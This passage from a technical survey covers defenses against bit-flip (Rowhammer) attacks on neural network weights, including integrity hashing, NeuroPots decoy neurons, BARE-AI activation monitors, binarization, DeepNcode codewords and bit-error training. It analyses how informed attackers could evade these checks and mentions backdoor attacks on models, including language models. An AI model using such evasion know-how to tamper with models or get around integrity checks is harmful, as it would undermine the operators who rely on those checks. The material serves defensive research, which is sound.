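A check shows only that the weights were correct when the program read them, so a check at loading time can't detect bits an attacker flips afterwards. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, propose hashing models on the graphics card, since hashing a 100-gigabyte model on an ordinary processor can take several minutes. Hashing on the card also detects changes made after a processor's check but before the model reaches the card. It can't detect a later flip in the card's memory unless the card repeats the check.

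Frequent checks limit how much damage an attacker can do before being detected. *Don't Knock!* gives hammering times of 190 to 400 milliseconds per row, so an attack that needs 13 flips in different rows, made one after another, would take at least 2.5 seconds. A check every 147 milliseconds would probably catch it after the first flip or two. But one flip is enough to ruin some language models, and an attacker can start hammering before a check and flip the bit just after it.

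A program can avoid this problem by checking all the weights after it computes an answer and releasing the answer only if the check passes. Any flip that affected the answer should still be there during the check, because the attacker can't normally flip the same cell back. ModelShield works this way. A language model could do the same by releasing text in batches of 100 tokens, which would delay the text by about 0.15 seconds at the speeds above.

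*SAVE* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea layer by layer. While the card computes one layer, the system copies the previous layer's weights back to the host and compares them with a clean copy. This needs no hash, so there can be no collisions, and it added less than 9% to the running time. SAVE targets random faults in devices such as satellites, and it relies on the host's copy staying intact. It would also be slow for a large language model, because copying back 7 gigabytes of weights over a link of 64 gigabytes per second takes 110 milliseconds, about 75 times as long as the card needs to read them.

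### Where to keep the references

Like RADAR, HASHTAG keeps its reference signatures on the processor chip. Javaheripi and Koushanfar add that the secrets would be safe even in main memory, because at less than 5 kilobytes they are too small a target. This argument covers only attempts to change the secrets. B3FA uses a Rowhammer side channel to read bits from memory, and an attacker who read HASHTAG's tables this way could calculate collisions.

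With a keyed code, only the key has to stay secret, and the codes can be stored next to the weights, as in memory integrity checking. If the model runs on a graphics card, the host computer could do the final comparison, so that flips in the card's memory can't alter the reference. These measures don't help if the attacker corrupts the compiled program that performs the check.

### Reloading a clean copy

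When a hash doesn't match, Javaheripi and Koushanfar tell the user to remove the model and reload the original weights. Running the damaged model again would not help, because the flipped bits stay in memory. Reloading restores full accuracy, which zeroing weights can't guarantee. Hosseini and colleagues did keep ResNet-18's accuracy at up to 68.96% by zeroing very small groups of weights.

The reload has to come from a clean source. Operating systems keep recently read files in memory, and Abumandour and colleagues note that several earlier attacks flipped bits in this cached copy of the model file. The operating system doesn't detect the change, so a program that reopens the file may get the same damaged weights. The program should bypass the cache, read the file from disk and check its hash before using the model.

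The attacker can flip the same bit again if the weight returns to the same place in memory. Reloading a 7-gigabyte model from a fast solid-state drive takes about a second, so if the attacker needs 0.4 seconds to flip the bit again, the model would be offline about 70% of the time. Hashing small blocks separately greatly reduces this downtime, because the program can reload just the damaged block in milliseconds. The program should also move the block to a different part of memory.

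## NeuroPots: decoy neurons and monitoring of the model's behavior

HASHTAG depends on predicting which layers an attacker will choose. In *NeuroPots*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2023) tried to influence that choice instead. They ran progressive bit search on ResNet-20 three times with different input data. Each run concentrated its flips in a few layers, but no layer received a flip in all three runs. They therefore planted decoys, which they call honey neurons, to make the search more likely to select certain weights. The defender then checks only those weights.

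### How a decoy attracts the search

A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. Each weight carries the activation of one neuron to a neuron in the next layer, and the gradient of the loss for that weight is

gradient = activation × error signal

where the error signal measures how strongly the loss depends on the receiving neuron. If the defender multiplies a neuron's activation by a factor γ, the gradients of all its outgoing weights grow by the same factor. Progressive bit search ranks bits by gradient, so these weights move up the list.

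The defender divides the outgoing weights by γ to keep the model's answers the same. The example below uses stored 8-bit weights and flips the top bit.

| Neuron | Activation | Weight | Product | Weight after flip | Product after flip | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 20 | 60 | −108 | −324 | −384 |
| Decoy, γ = 2 | 6 | 10 | 60 | −118 | −708 | −768 |

Before the flip, both neurons contribute the same amount to the next layer. The flip changes either weight by 128 steps, but the decoy's larger activation doubles the effect on the next layer. The decoy therefore also ranks high when the attacker tests the best candidates and measures the actual loss.

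Clean accuracy drops slightly because the smaller weights have to be rounded to whole numbers again. With γ = 3, for example, a stored weight of 1 becomes 0. A defender with training data can instead fine-tune the network, adding a penalty that pushes each decoy's activation towards γ times its old value. In the tests, fine-tuning reduced accuracy about as much as simple rescaling did.

Liu and colleagues chose the decoys at random, usually across ten layers, and skipped neurons that always output zero. They kept γ at 3 or below so that the decoys would not all be among the most active neurons, where an attacker might look for them. In convolutional layers, a decoy is a whole channel. Its weights span many memory pages, which helps catch an attacker who can flip only one bit per page.

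### Checking and repairing the decoys

The program adds up the decoy weights in each filter and compares the result with the correct sum. It computes the sum by feeding ones into the decoy channel and zeros into the others, much as LIMA does. If the sums differ, the program replaces the filter's decoy weights with a clean copy from protected storage. This restores them exactly, whereas RADAR can only set them to zero. As with RADAR's unmasked checksum, two opposite flips in the same filter can cancel out.

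The check takes little time because the decoy weights are a tiny part of the model, about 0.5% in ResNet-34. Liu and colleagues also tried monitoring randomly chosen neurons. To detect more than 90% of attacks on ResNet-20, they had to monitor at least half of its neurons, which added 1.82 milliseconds to a run of 1.13 milliseconds. Checking 20 decoys added 0.11 milliseconds.

### Detection, recovery and cost

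Liu and colleagues attacked each of six 8-bit models 50 times with ordinary progressive bit search. NeuroPots detected every attack. The researchers counted a repair as successful if accuracy returned to within 3 points of the original model's.

| Model | Clean accuracy | With decoys | Successful repairs | Added time | Added storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 90.34% | 90.24% | 96% | 9.7% | 3.7 KB |
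| VGG-16 | 92.07% | 91.82% | 98% | 1.4% | 120 KB |
| AlexNet | 57.47% | 56.04% | 88% | 1.8% | 570 KB |
| ResNet-34 | 72.56% | 71.05% | 90% | 5.1% | 99 KB |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.89% | 69.96% | 84% | 1.1% | 3.8 KB |
| WideResNet-28 | 97.73% | 97.12% | 86% | 4.5% | 330 KB |

The 3-point limit is stricter for some models than for others. On MobileNetV2, the decoys alone use up almost two of the three points.

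The model can recover even if some flips miss the decoys. In three example attacks on VGG-16, 77%, 100% and 60% of the flips hit decoys, and the repair raised accuracy from about 11% to between 90.3% and 91.3%. In all three attacks, the first three flips hit decoys. Progressive bit search chooses each flip to add to the damage from the earlier ones, so undoing the early flips makes the remaining ones much less harmful.

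Decoys also make the model easier to break. They reduced the average number of flips the attack needed from 13 to 4 on ResNet-20 and from 32 to 10 on VGG-16, so a model with decoys is more vulnerable than an ordinary one if the check stops running. To make the rest of the network more robust, *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) combined NeuroPots with a training method that leaves fewer sensitive weights. With the same number of decoys, this doubled the number of flips the attacker needed to lower accuracy by more than 10%.

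Detection is easier than repair because a single flip in a decoy weight is enough to reveal an attack. In one test with one flip per memory page, about 70% of flips hit decoys. If flips were independent, the probability that four flips all miss the decoys would be 0.3^4, or under 1%. But an attack that needs only one flip, as some attacks on language models do, would go undetected about 30% of the time at that rate.

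### Attackers who look for the decoys

Liu and colleagues also tested attackers who know how NeuroPots works but not where the decoys are. Each attacker could flip only one bit per page. The repair rates below are ranges over the six models.

| Attacker's strategy | Successful repairs | Flips, ResNet-20 | Flips, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the defense | 78–92% | 5 | 22 |
| Skip the 2% of bits with the largest gradients | 64–88% | 17 | 75 |
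| Skip the 5% most active neurons | 68–86% | 20 | 80 |
| Attack only the 5% most active neurons | 76–90% | 17 | 62 |
| Skip neurons hit repeatedly in trial attacks | 74–90% | 19 | 60 |

NeuroPots still detected every attack. These strategies avoid some decoys but not all, and they need more flips, which gives each attack more chances to hit one. Even if each flip independently had only a one-in-five chance of hitting a decoy, 17 flips would all miss just 2% of the time. When attackers skipped the top 10% of gradients instead of the top 2%, they needed 14 to 15 times as many flips on AlexNet and ResNet-34 as an ordinary attack on the unprotected models. NeuroPots again detected every attack.

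None of these attackers compared the protected model with the original. If the defender started from an openly published model, an attacker could run both versions on the same inputs and look for neurons whose activations had doubled or tripled. Choosing the decoys at random would not prevent this.

An attacker who knows where the decoys are can avoid them. To counter this, Liu and colleagues designed a stronger version that turns every neuron in the most sensitive layers into a decoy. In moderately sensitive layers, it also uses a γ below 1 to make some ordinary neurons less attractive to the attacker. An attacker who avoided both groups needed 243 flips on ResNet-20, compared with 14 on the unprotected model, and 130 on ResNet-34, compared with 10.

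Those figures probably overstate the protection. The program checks only the decoys, so the attacker has no reason to avoid the neurons with γ below 1. A flip in a neuron with γ = 0.5 does half the usual damage but raises no alarm.

### Attackers who don't follow gradients

NeuroPots relies on the attacker ranking bits by gradient, but Deep Neural Lesion, an attack described in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, needs neither gradients nor data. It flips the signs of the largest weights in the first ten layers, with at most one flip per filter kernel because a second can partly undo the first. Two flips reduced the ImageNet accuracy of a floating-point ResNet-50 by 99.8%.

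Rescaling could even steer this attack away from the decoys, because it divides their outgoing weights by γ, which lowers those weights in a ranking by size. The same applies to B3FA, which also selects weights by size. Abumandour and colleagues say that their attack on biases and normalization weights never needs to touch a decoy weight. They didn't test it against NeuroPots, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only gradient-based attacks.

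NeuroPots also can't show that a repaired model is intact, because it doesn't check the other weights. *Crossfire*, a study of graph neural networks by Kummer and colleagues, raises this objection and adds that random selection can pick unimportant neurons and miss important ones. Its defense chooses decoys by gradient and adds hashes for every layer, row and column, so that mismatches in a row and a column locate the damaged weight. It also sets the smallest weights to zero in advance, so that zeroing a damaged weight often restores its correct value.

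Across 2,160 experiments with up to 55 bit flips, Crossfire was 21.8% more likely than the competing defenses to restore the exact model. Its hashes cover the whole network, so detection no longer depends on luring the attacker to decoy neurons.

### BARE-AI: monitoring activations

To detect an attack, BARE-AI looks for the effects of flipped bits in the network's activations rather than inspecting the weights. Rahaman and colleagues designed it as a set of counters built into an AI chip. For each layer, the counters record statistics such as the average activation, the share of activations near zero (sparsity), the activations' total energy, and how often extreme values occur. They also measure how far the activations have drifted from a stored profile of the clean model.

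A small classifier, trained on runs of clean and attacked models, uses these statistics to detect attacks. If it detects one, BARE-AI calculates an index for each layer, which is the average relative deviation of the layer's statistics from their clean values. For example, if a layer has two statistics that deviate by 20% and 30%, its index is 25%. BARE-AI then flags layers whose rise in index exceeds the average rise by more than two standard deviations.

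This rule could miss damaged layers. If the formula takes the average and standard deviation across the layers of one network, as it appears to, at most a fifth of the layers can exceed the limit, yet one early flip can disturb every later layer. Rahaman and colleagues report which layers scored highest in two models, but not how often the index identified the layer the attacker had changed.

In the flagged layers, BARE-AI calculates for each weight w

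z = (w − mean) / standard deviation

using the layer's clean mean and standard deviation. It resets a weight to the mean if z is too far from zero. This requires only two stored numbers per layer, but it can't recover the original weight.

### BARE-AI's results

BARE-AI's detection rate against progressive bit search was 95% to 96% on three image models. For floating-point weights, the rate was 95% to 98% when the attacker flipped exponent bits, 90% to 93% for sign bits and 70% to 75% for mantissa bits. When attackers chose flips to keep the monitored statistics normal, the detection rate was still at least 93.8%.

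| Model | Flips | Clean accuracy | Attacked | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 15 | 69.8% | 0.1% | 67.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 20 | 75.3% | 5.2% | 72.5% |
| ViT-B (image transformer) | 20 | 85.0% | 25.0% | 81.0% |
| BERT-Large | 200 | 91.0% | 1.25% | 9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100 | 67.3% | 22.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 100 | 67.8% | 15.0% | 28.0% |

The last three are language models. Rahaman and colleagues say these models recover poorly because errors build up through many layers and the repair cannot restore exact values.

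Recovery was also poor on image models when the attacker used Deep Neural Lesion. After 100 sign flips, the repair raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 29.3% to only 46.9%, compared with 93.1% before the attack. This is probably because flipping a weight's sign doesn't make it more of an outlier. In a layer with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, flipping a weight of 0.5 changes its z-score from 5 to −5. Any limit strict enough to remove the damaged weight would also remove healthy weights of the same size.

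Elsewhere, the paper reports a recovery of 94.1% for a ResNet-18 that an attack had reduced to the same 29.3%. This can't be ordinary accuracy because it is higher than the model's clean accuracy, so 46.9% is the safer figure to cite.

BARE-AI adds less than 3% to energy use, less than 4% to chip area and about 10% to running time. With only 20 counters, the added time falls to 6.3% and detection is 93.6%. Rahaman and colleagues measured detection with a large classifier in software but calculated the hardware overhead for a much smaller network on the chip. They don't report how well the small network detects attacks.

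False alarms are a bigger practical problem. In tests with one to eight random flips, BARE-AI had a false-alarm rate of 2.9% to 4.2%. Depending on how the paper counts, this is either the share of alarms that were false or the share of clean runs that raised an alarm. If it is the second and BARE-AI judges each input separately, a model that processes 100 images per second would raise about three false alarms every second. Each could trigger a repair that overwrites healthy weights. NeuroPots avoids this problem because its sums change only when a weight changes.

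### Attacks that affect only a few inputs

Monitoring activations can reveal a flipped weight only when the flip noticeably changes the activations for the current input. Under a targeted attack, most inputs may produce nearly normal activations. With a backdoor like the one in *Don't Knock!*, the monitor might have nothing to detect until a picture contains the attacker's pattern.

Even if the monitor reacts at that moment, the real alarm may be hard to tell from false ones. If one input in 10,000 contains the pattern and 3% of normal inputs cause a false alarm, the operator would get about 300 false alarms for every real one. Rahaman and colleagues report no test of an attack limited to chosen inputs.

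Language models add another difficulty because their output can look normal while being wrong. *SANAI* cites the SilentStriker attack, which keeps the text fluent but changes the answer, so an operator who watches for gibberish would miss it. Checker models, which compare the outputs of two networks, also can't reveal a backdoor before a triggering input arrives.

Checks on the weights don't depend on the input. NeuroPots detected all 50 targeted attacks on each of its six models and repaired between 80% and 98% of them, although these attacks also used gradients to choose which bits to flip.

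## Binary, clustered and encoded weights

Some defenses limit in advance how much a flip can do, whereas checksums and decoys deal with flips that have already changed a weight. *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack* (He, Rakin and colleagues, 2020) proposed two ways of training a network so that no single bit flip can change a weight much. *DeepNcode* works without retraining the network. It stores each weight in a longer form, so that an attacker has to flip several bits to turn one valid weight into another.

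### Flips in 8-bit and 4-bit weights

A flip in the top bit moves an 8-bit weight by 128 steps, about the size of the largest weight in its layer. elliothe's *Bit-Flips Attack and Defense*, the published code for the paper by He and colleagues, includes logs of such flips. In ResNet-18, one flip changed a weight from −1 to 127. In MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, changing one weight from −41 to 87 reduced ImageNet accuracy from 71.1% to about 0.2%.

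Using fewer bits per weight doesn't help against bit flips until only one bit is left. Flipping the top bit of a 4-bit weight changes it by 8 steps, and the largest weight is 7, so the change is slightly larger relative to the largest weight than it would be with 8 bits. *ZeBRA* (2021), which presents an attack that generates its own input data, also ran ordinary progressive bit search 50 times on each of several networks. The results fit this explanation: against a ResNet-20, the search needed 30 flips on average with 8-bit weights and 17 with 4-bit weights.

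### Binarization-aware training

Binarization-aware training gives each weight only two possible values, +α and −α. The training program keeps a floating-point copy of every weight. In each step, it calculates α as the average absolute value of the layer's weights and runs the network with α times the sign of each weight. It then uses the gradients to adjust the floating-point copy. If a layer's weights are 0.31, −0.08, 0.12 and −0.29, α is 0.20, so the network runs with 0.20, −0.20, 0.20 and −0.20. After training, the owner keeps only each layer's α and one bit per weight.

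When weights are binary, a bit flip can only reverse a weight's sign. The network also gets much smaller, but it loses accuracy because it can no longer weight some connections more heavily than others.

### Piecewise clustering

Piecewise clustering is a milder version. The weights keep their 8 bits, but training adds a penalty that pulls them towards two values in each layer, one positive and one negative:

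total loss = L + λ · Σ ( ‖W⁺ − mean(W⁺)‖₂ + ‖W⁻ − mean(W⁻)‖₂ )

L is the ordinary training loss, and the sum runs over all layers. W⁺ is the set of positive weights in a layer, and W⁻ is the set of negative ones. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares, so each term measures how far the weights in one set are spread around that set's average. λ sets the strength of the penalty and is 0.001 in the published code.

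In the four-weight layer above, the positive weights average 0.215 and each is 0.095 from that average, which gives a term of 0.134. The negative weights give a term of 0.148. The penalty for this layer is therefore 0.001 × 0.282, or about 0.0003. Training can lower the penalty by moving 0.31 and 0.12 closer together, as long as this doesn't raise L by more than it lowers the penalty.

### The largest change per flip

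To compare the formats, suppose a layer's weights have an average size of 0.05 and the largest is 0.40. Clustering keeps the average at 0.05 but reduces the largest to 0.12. The table shows how a weight of 0.05 changes when an attacker flips its top bit, or its only bit in the binary case.

| Format | Stored value | After the flip | New weight | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 16 | −112 | −0.353 | 0.403 |
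| 4-bit | 1 | −7 | −0.400 | 0.457 |
| 8-bit, clustered | 53 | −75 | −0.071 | 0.121 |
| Binary | +1 | −1 | −0.050 | 0.100 |

The flip changes the ordinary 8-bit weight by eight times the average weight, the clustered weight by 2.4 times the average and the binary weight by twice the average.

Perfect clustering would work even better than binary weights. If every weight were exactly 0.05 or −0.05, the stored values would be 127 and −127, and a flip would turn 127 into −1, which almost deletes the weight but doesn't reverse it. Binary weights have no outliers, but clustering can leave some in practice because the penalty competes with accuracy during training. Since the scale factor depends on the largest weight, a single outlier of 0.40 would bring the change from a flip back up to 0.403 for every weight in the layer.

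### How many more flips the attack needs

He and colleagues report that pushing accuracy below 11% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, took 19.3 times as many flips on ResNet-20 and 480.1 times as many on VGG-11 as it did without a defense. Later figures from an overlapping team are much lower. *RA-BNN* (Rakin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists 20 flips for an unprotected ResNet-20, 42 with piecewise clustering (about twice as many) and 89 with binary weights (about four and a half times as many). Clean accuracy fell from 91.7% to 90.0% with clustering and 89.0% with binary weights.

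The gain also depends heavily on the network. Binarizing the weights of a ResNet-18 raised the number of flips an attack needed from 17 to 157, with almost no loss of accuracy. For a small VGG network, the number rose only from 34 to 48, which hardly hinders an attacker.

Some of this variation comes from the attack. In the *ZeBRA* tests, progressive bit search ruined an unprotected ResNet-20 with 8 flips when it started from the best batch of images, but had not succeeded after 50 with the worst batch. A multiple calculated from a few runs can be off by a large factor, and absolute flip counts are a better guide.

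Clustering also does little against a targeted attack. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021) describes an attack that changes the network's prediction for one chosen image. Clustering raised the average number of flips from about 6 to 19, but the attack still succeeded every time.

### RA-BNN: binary activations and extra channels

RA-BNN, first released in 2021, also makes the activations binary, except for the inputs to the first and last layers. Each binary activation is +1 or −1, depending on whether the neuron's sum is positive or negative.

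Binary activations make the network much harder to break, because a neuron's output can stay the same when one of its weights is flipped. Suppose a neuron has 64 inputs, and 40 of the products of weight and input are +1 and 24 are −1. Their sum is 16, so the neuron outputs +1. Flipping a weight whose product is +1 reduces the sum to 14, and the neuron still outputs +1. The attacker would need nine such flips to make the sum negative. Neurons whose sums are close to zero are easier to switch, but they differ from image to image. On ResNet-20, binary activations raised the number of flips needed to break the network from 89 to 1,080, but lowered clean accuracy from 89.0% to 82.3%.

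Rakin and colleagues recover most of this loss by making the network wider. Tripling the number of channels in every layer would do it, but each layer's weights connect its input channels to its output channels, so the model would grow ninefold. They let training decide where to add channels instead:

1. Every possible channel gets a mask, which multiplies its weights by 0 or 1. Training starts with the channels of the normal network.
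2. The program trains the masks together with the weights. Random noise in the masks makes it try channels both on and off. When a mask first switches from 0 to 1, the network gains a channel.
3. Once the network has stopped growing, the program discards the unused channels and the masks and trains the weights again.

Width alone gives little protection. An 8-bit ResNet-20 with four times as many channels per layer needed 36 flips instead of 28.

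The table shows the results against untargeted progressive bit search. Rakin and colleagues stopped the attack at 5,000 flips and reported the attacker's best of three runs. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Test | Version | Size (megabits) | Clean accuracy | After attack | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small VGG | 8-bit | 37.4 | 93.5% | 10.8% | 34 |
| | binary weights and activations | 4.7 | 88.8% | 11.0% | 1,969 |
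| | RA-BNN | 26.2 | 91.8% | 80.4% | 5,000 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8-bit | 89.4 | 93.7% | 10.0% | 17 |
| | binary weights and activations | 11.2 | 91.1% | 11.0% | 666 |
| | RA-BNN | 31.9 | 92.9% | 39.9% | 5,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8-bit | 90.6 | 75.2% | 1.0% | 23 |
| | binary weights and activations | 11.3 | 66.1% | 15.5% | 5,000 |
| | RA-BNN | 39.5 | 72.3% | 54.2% | 5,000 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 8-bit | 93.6 | 69.1% | 0.1% | 13 |
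| | binary weights and activations | 11.7 | 51.9% | 4.3% | 5,000 |
| | RA-BNN | 73.1 | 60.9% | 37.1% | 5,000 |

The grown networks are 3 to 6 times as large as the plain binary ones but still smaller than the 8-bit originals. On ImageNet, at least, RA-BNN's accuracy is about 8 points lower than the 8-bit model's.

Rakin and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that RA-BNN can "completely defeat" the attack. The ImageNet model lost 24 points, and the grown ResNet-20 did no better than guessing after 1,150 flips. That is about 58 times as many flips as the unprotected model needed, while *DeepNcode* cites a figure of more than 125 times from the 2021 version of the paper. An attack that sends all images to one class ruined the grown ResNet-18 with 4,230 flips. Rakin and colleagues don't report an attack that changes the answer only for chosen inputs, which usually takes far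 fewer flips.

The flip counts may overstate the defense's strength, because progressive bit search needs gradients and the sign function, which is flat on both sides of zero, provides almost none. Rakin and colleagues therefore train with a smooth curve that gets steeper until it resembles the sign function. By the end of training, the curve's gradient is zero for every input more than √2/10 (about 0.14) from zero. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, about 89% of neurons pass no gradient back. An attack that used this final curve would have ranked the bits without most of the gradient information. An adaptive attacker could rank bits with a smoother curve, or try out flips and measure the loss directly, but the paper includes neither test.

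### DeepNcode: weights as codewords

*DeepNcode* replaces each stored weight with a longer codeword from a fixed list. A 4-bit weight has 16 possible values and a 7-bit word has 128, so 112 of the 7-bit words are invalid. Finding an invalid word in memory means that a bit has flipped. The method needs no retraining and leaves clean accuracy unchanged.

The strength of a code depends on its distance, the smallest number of flips that turns one codeword into another. A code with distance 3 detects up to two flips in a weight, and a code with distance 4 detects up to three.

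| Weights | Codeword length | Distance | Flips always detected | Extra memory | Flips to ruin ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 7 | 3 | 2 | 75% | 100 |
| 4-bit | 8 | 4 | 3 | 100% | 114 |
| 4-bit | 9 | 4 | 3 | 125% | 115 |
| 8-bit | 12 | 3 | 2 | 50% | 223 |
| 8-bit | 13 | 4 | 3 | 62.5% | 223 |
| 8-bit | 14 | 4 | 3 | 75% | 242 |

Without the code, progressive bit search needed 15 flips on the 4-bit ResNet-20 and 19 on the 8-bit one, on average.

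These are Hamming codes, the same family as the SECDED code in error-correcting memory, but *DeepNcode* uses them only to detect errors. Correcting invalid words would weaken the defense. Every 7-bit word is either a codeword or one flip away from exactly one codeword, so two flips in a word would always make the program restore the wrong weight.

### Choosing a cheaper change

To protect best against the changes seen in earlier simulated attacks, *DeepNcode* assigns the most distant codewords to values that differ only in the most significant bit. In 7,500 of these attacks, 71% of the changes to 4-bit weights and 80% of those to 8-bit weights affected that bit.

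An attacker who knows the code can aim for a neighboring value instead. The 7-bit code stores −1 as 1000110, 7 as 0111001 and 6 as 1110010. Changing −1 to 7 takes seven flips, but changing it to 6 takes only three and does almost as much damage.

| Change | Ordinary 4-bit weight | 7-bit code | 8-bit code | 9-bit code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 7 | 1 flip | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| −1 to 6 | 2 flips | 3 | 4 | 5 |
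| −2 to 6 | 1 flip | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| −2 to 7 | 2 flips | 3 | 4 | 5 |

For −2, the cheaper change is even the larger one.

The tests didn't include such an attacker. The paper took attacks on unprotected networks and calculated how many flips the same weight changes would need with the code. In its example, an attack changes two weights from −1 to 7 and one from −2 to 6, which takes 3 flips without the code and 21 with it. An informed attacker could choose 6, 6 and 7 as the new values and would need only 9. Compared with an attack that flips one bit per weight, the code guarantees an increase in flips by a factor of 3 or 4, depending on its distance. The paper reports average factors of about 7 for 4-bit weights and 12 for 8-bit weights.

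### The time it takes to decode

The program has to decode the weights before it can use them. For a 4-bit ResNet-20 on a desktop processor, decoding took 0.31 milliseconds and running the network took 0.83 milliseconds, so decoding before every run adds 37% to the running time. The length of the code makes almost no difference to decoding time; a ResNet-18 took about 13.5 milliseconds with any of the six codes.

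*DeepNcode* suggests decoding only once per 1,000 runs, which makes the added time negligible. But the program has to keep the decoded weights between decodings. If it keeps them in main memory, they are ordinary 4-bit or 8-bit weights again, and one flip in the top bit does as much damage as it would without the encoding. A ResNet-20 may fit into the processor's cache, where Rowhammer can't reach it, but a large model won't. The paper's memory figures don't include this decoded copy.

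The paper argues for infrequent checks by assuming that an attacker flips about 0.31 bits per second, a rate taken from a Rowhammer attack that recovered secret keys. It calculates that the fastest attack on a protected 4-bit ResNet-20, which needs 36 flips on average, takes 11 seconds. It seems to have multiplied the flips by the rate instead of dividing, because 36 flips at 0.31 per second take almost two minutes. Even the corrected time is a poor guide, because all the bits of a codeword normally sit next to each other in one memory row. An attacker who finds three weak cells in the right places can flip them together in a single round of hammering.

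### How many flips an attacker can place

Researchers disagree widely about how many flips are realistic. *Aegis* (2023), which describes a defense against targeted attacks, cites a limit of 24 flips from Rowhammer work on cloud machines and allows its own attackers 50. Rakin and colleagues justify their limit of 5,000 with an attack that took 95 hours to flip 91 bits. At that speed, 5,000 flips would take seven months, compared with four and a half hours at the rate in *DeepNcode*. GPUThor, the attack on Nvidia cards by Lin and colleagues, produced about 600 flips per hour on an RTX A6000.

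Speed is therefore a weak argument for these defenses. The positions of the flips matter more, because the attacker needs weak cells in exactly the right places. Binary networks fit into very few memory pages, which gives them an advantage here that the raw counts don't show. The table assumes 4-kilobyte pages and the flip counts for ResNet-20 above.

| Version | Pages | Flips needed | Flips per page |
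|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 66 | 20 | 0.3 |
| Binary weights | 8 | 89 | 11 |
| RA-BNN | 58 | 1,150 | 20 |

The median in the survey that Abumandour and colleagues cite is 33 weak cells per million. At that rate, a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 140 pages with a weak cell at a given position, but the expected number of pages with weak cells at two given positions is only 0.005. An attacker who needs 11 or 20 flips per page would have to use whichever useful bits happen to lie on weak cells, and would probably need to flip many more bits.

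This advantage disappears if the software doesn't pack the weights. If a program stores each binary weight as a full byte or a floating-point number, as research code often does, the attacker can flip the other bits too.

The same reasoning favors *DeepNcode*, because an attack needs three flips in a single codeword. At GPUThor's rate on the RTX A5000, the expected number of 7-bit codewords with three flips by chance is about 0.0009 in a quarter of a gigabyte. An informed attacker therefore faces a much harder task than the factor of 3 suggests, as long as the program checks the codewords and doesn't leave decoded weights in memory. Keyed codes over large blocks detect more with far less storage, but unlike *DeepNcode*, they need a secret key.

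### Scale factors and language models

None of these defenses protects the scale factors, biases and normalization weights, which usually remain floating-point numbers. A binary layer has the fewest of these parameters, but each one affects many weights. In RA-BNN, the binary activations limit the harm from an overly large scale factor, since the next layer receives only signs. Flipping the sign bit of a scale factor could still reverse every output that depends on it.

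All the tests described here used image classifiers, the largest with 73 million binary weights. A 7-billion-parameter language model has about a hundred times as many weights. Even if a binary version had to be six times larger, as on ImageNet, its 42 billion weights would take up 5.3 gigabytes, less than the 7 gigabytes of an 8-bit version. But the owner would have to retrain the model with binary weights and activations, and the ImageNet results give little reason to expect the same quality afterwards.

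*DeepNcode* could be applied to a trained language model. With 4-bit weights, a 7-billion-parameter model would grow from 3.5 gigabytes to between 6.1 and 7.9 gigabytes. Decoding the whole model at the speed measured for ResNet-18 would take about eight seconds, far too long to repeat for every token. A graphics card could instead decode the weights as it reads them, which would also avoid storing a decoded copy in memory. With the shortest codes, the card would have to read 75% more data for 4-bit weights and 50% more for 8-bit weights, so each token would take at least that much longer for a single user.

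## Aegis and output codes: retraining and randomizing a network against targeted flips

He and colleagues designed binary and clustered weights to resist untargeted attacks by reducing how much a flip changes a weight. But binary weights can make targeted attacks easier. *Aegis* reports that TBT, an attack that plants a backdoor in a network's last layer, needed 206 flips in an ordinary network and 50 in one with binary weights. Some other defenses retrain the network so that a flip affects the output less, and others add randomness so that the attacker can't tell which bits will matter.

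### Training under random bit errors

Random bit error training started as a way to save energy. A chip that runs neural networks uses less power if its memory runs at a lower voltage, but some memory cells then return wrong bits. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, trained networks to tolerate such errors, extending a method from *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020). Each training step has four parts:

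1. The program clips every weight to a narrow range, such as −0.1 to 0.1, and converts the weights to 8-bit integers.
2. It runs a batch of images through the network and calculates the gradients.
3. It flips every bit in a copy of the weights with a small probability, such as 1%, and calculates the gradients for the damaged copy.
4. It uses both sets of gradients to update the undamaged weights.

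Training has to use new flips at every step. When Stutz and colleagues trained a network on one fixed pattern of flips, it misclassified 7.9% of images with that pattern present, but 14.1% when only some of those flips occurred.

The main test used a small network with 5.5 million weights and the ten-class CIFAR-10 images. With ordinary training, flipping 1% of the network's 44 million bits at random raised the error rate from 4.3% to 32.1%. The rate rose only from 4.8% to 8.9% when the network was trained with clipping, and from 4.9% to 7.4% when it was trained with both clipping and random flips. Clipping accounted for most of the improvement. A network whose weights must all stay small can give a confident answer only by using many of them at once, so it depends less on any single weight.

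The next table shows the share of images misclassified after an attacker chose the flips, in the worst of 80 attempts.

| Training | No flips | 160 flips | 320 flips | 640 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.9% | 91.2% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Clipping | 5.3% | 20.5% | 60.8% | 83.9% |
| Clipping and random flips | 5.4% | 14.7% | 33.9% | 80.4% |
| Clipping and chosen flips | 5.5% | 15.2% | 26.2% | 77.4% |

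The network in the third row was trained with about 880,000 random flips in every step, yet 640 chosen flips nearly ruin it. Random changes push a neuron's sum in different directions and mostly cancel out, so 10,000 of them typically shift the sum only as far as 100 changes of the same size in one direction. Training on random flips also minimizes the average loss, and the rare combinations that an attacker looks for hardly affect that average.

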